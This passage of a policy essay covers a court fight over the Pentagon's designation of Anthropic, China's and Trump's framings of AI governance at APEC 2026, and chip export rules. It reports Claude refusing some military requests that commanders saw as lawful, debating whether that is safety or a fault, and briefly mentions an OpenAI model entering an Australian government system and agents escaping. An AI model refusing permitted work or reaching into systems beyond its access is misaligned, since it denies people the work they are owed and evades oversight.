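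The appeals court considered a law with a broader definition of risk. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), an opinion piece that quotes Bloomberg Law's reporting, explains that this law covers anyone able to deny, disrupt or manipulate a system's operation, so the Pentagon didn't have to show that Anthropic meant harm. According to court records, Claude refused some requests involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material about violence. The majority accepted that commanders could reasonably worry that a model might refuse a lawful task when they needed it, and rejected Anthropic's retaliation claim. At the end of September, the August ruling in California still appeared to be in force.

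Both sides can claim to be defending safety. Technical safety includes making a system do what its makers intend, and a Claude model that refuses to choose targets on its own is behaving as Anthropic intends. To a commander, the same refusal is a fault that might appear during an operation. Anthropic replies that today's models are not reliable enough to select and attack targets without a person, a position close to the one Trump and Xi seemed to accept in November.

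Khlaaf and Myers West's argument applies to both Anthropic and the Pentagon. If technologists shouldn't decide how much risk society accepts, then Anthropic shouldn't settle the rules for autonomous weapons through its contracts. But a private negotiation is no more democratic when the Pentagon wins it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group that supported Anthropic in court, makes a similar point about surveillance and wants Congress to write the rules (*Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic*, Homeland Security News Wire).

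The original designation looks excessive, even to someone who takes the Pentagon's worry about reliability seriously. As Lin observed in March, the Pentagon could have stopped using Claude. Instead it punished the company and, according to *The Washington Post*, kept using Claude in its bombing campaign in Iran. It is hard to believe that officials considered the model a serious danger to military systems while they relied on it in a war. Other companies may now hesitate to put safety limits into government contracts.

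### China's framing and the interests of other countries

Chinese leaders talk about AI mostly in terms of development and fair access. In July 2026, Xi said that AI "should not be a solo performance by a single country" and that unequal access could create "new historical injustices", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). He has also promoted a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which could set global rules and make AI a "public good", as Newsmax's *China's Xi Uses APEC to Challenge US on AI, Trade* (2025) reports. This language also serves China's interests, because China has strong open models to offer poorer countries, and a new organisation based in Shanghai would probably give it more influence than American export policy does.

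The Chinese framing also includes security, but the word covers different things. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (Guo and Zhang, 2026) measured which terms appear close together in official texts from 2023 to 2025. In Chinese texts, *ānquán* (safety or security) was most closely linked with stability. In American texts, safety was linked with robustness and reliability, and in EU texts with health. China and the United States could therefore both sign a promise of "AI safety" while China meant controlling online content and the United States meant testing software. Links between words are only a rough guide to policy, though, and the American texts include Biden's executive order, which Trump has revoked.

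At the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation" and anything that would "control or stifle SI", according to News' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026), although he added that the technology had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form* reports that he has repeatedly warned that international governance could hold the US back in its race with China. Yet he discussed human control of military AI with Xi the same day. He seems to object to worldwide rules much more than to understandings between the two leading powers.

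Other countries would have little say in such understandings, but AI accidents can affect them anyway, as Australia found when an OpenAI model entered one of its government systems. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, told the summit's participants that the lack of global governance posed an "enormous risk".

Some governments have moved closer to Washington instead. On 15 November, the United States and nine partners, including Australia, India, Singapore and Britain, signed a declaration on protecting sensitive technologies and supply chains, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*. Four days later, the new American rule began requiring a licence for advanced chips going to most customers in Singapore. India signed the declaration but also hosted the summit where Xi proposed an open-source AI community for the BRICS group of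 emerging economies.

Some countries want access to chips and models from both the United States and China, and a national security framing that sorts the world into allies and rivals makes that harder. These countries also need to know when an agent has escaped or a widely used model has failed a dangerous-capability test. The United States and China could share such warnings with them without agreeing to any global regulation.
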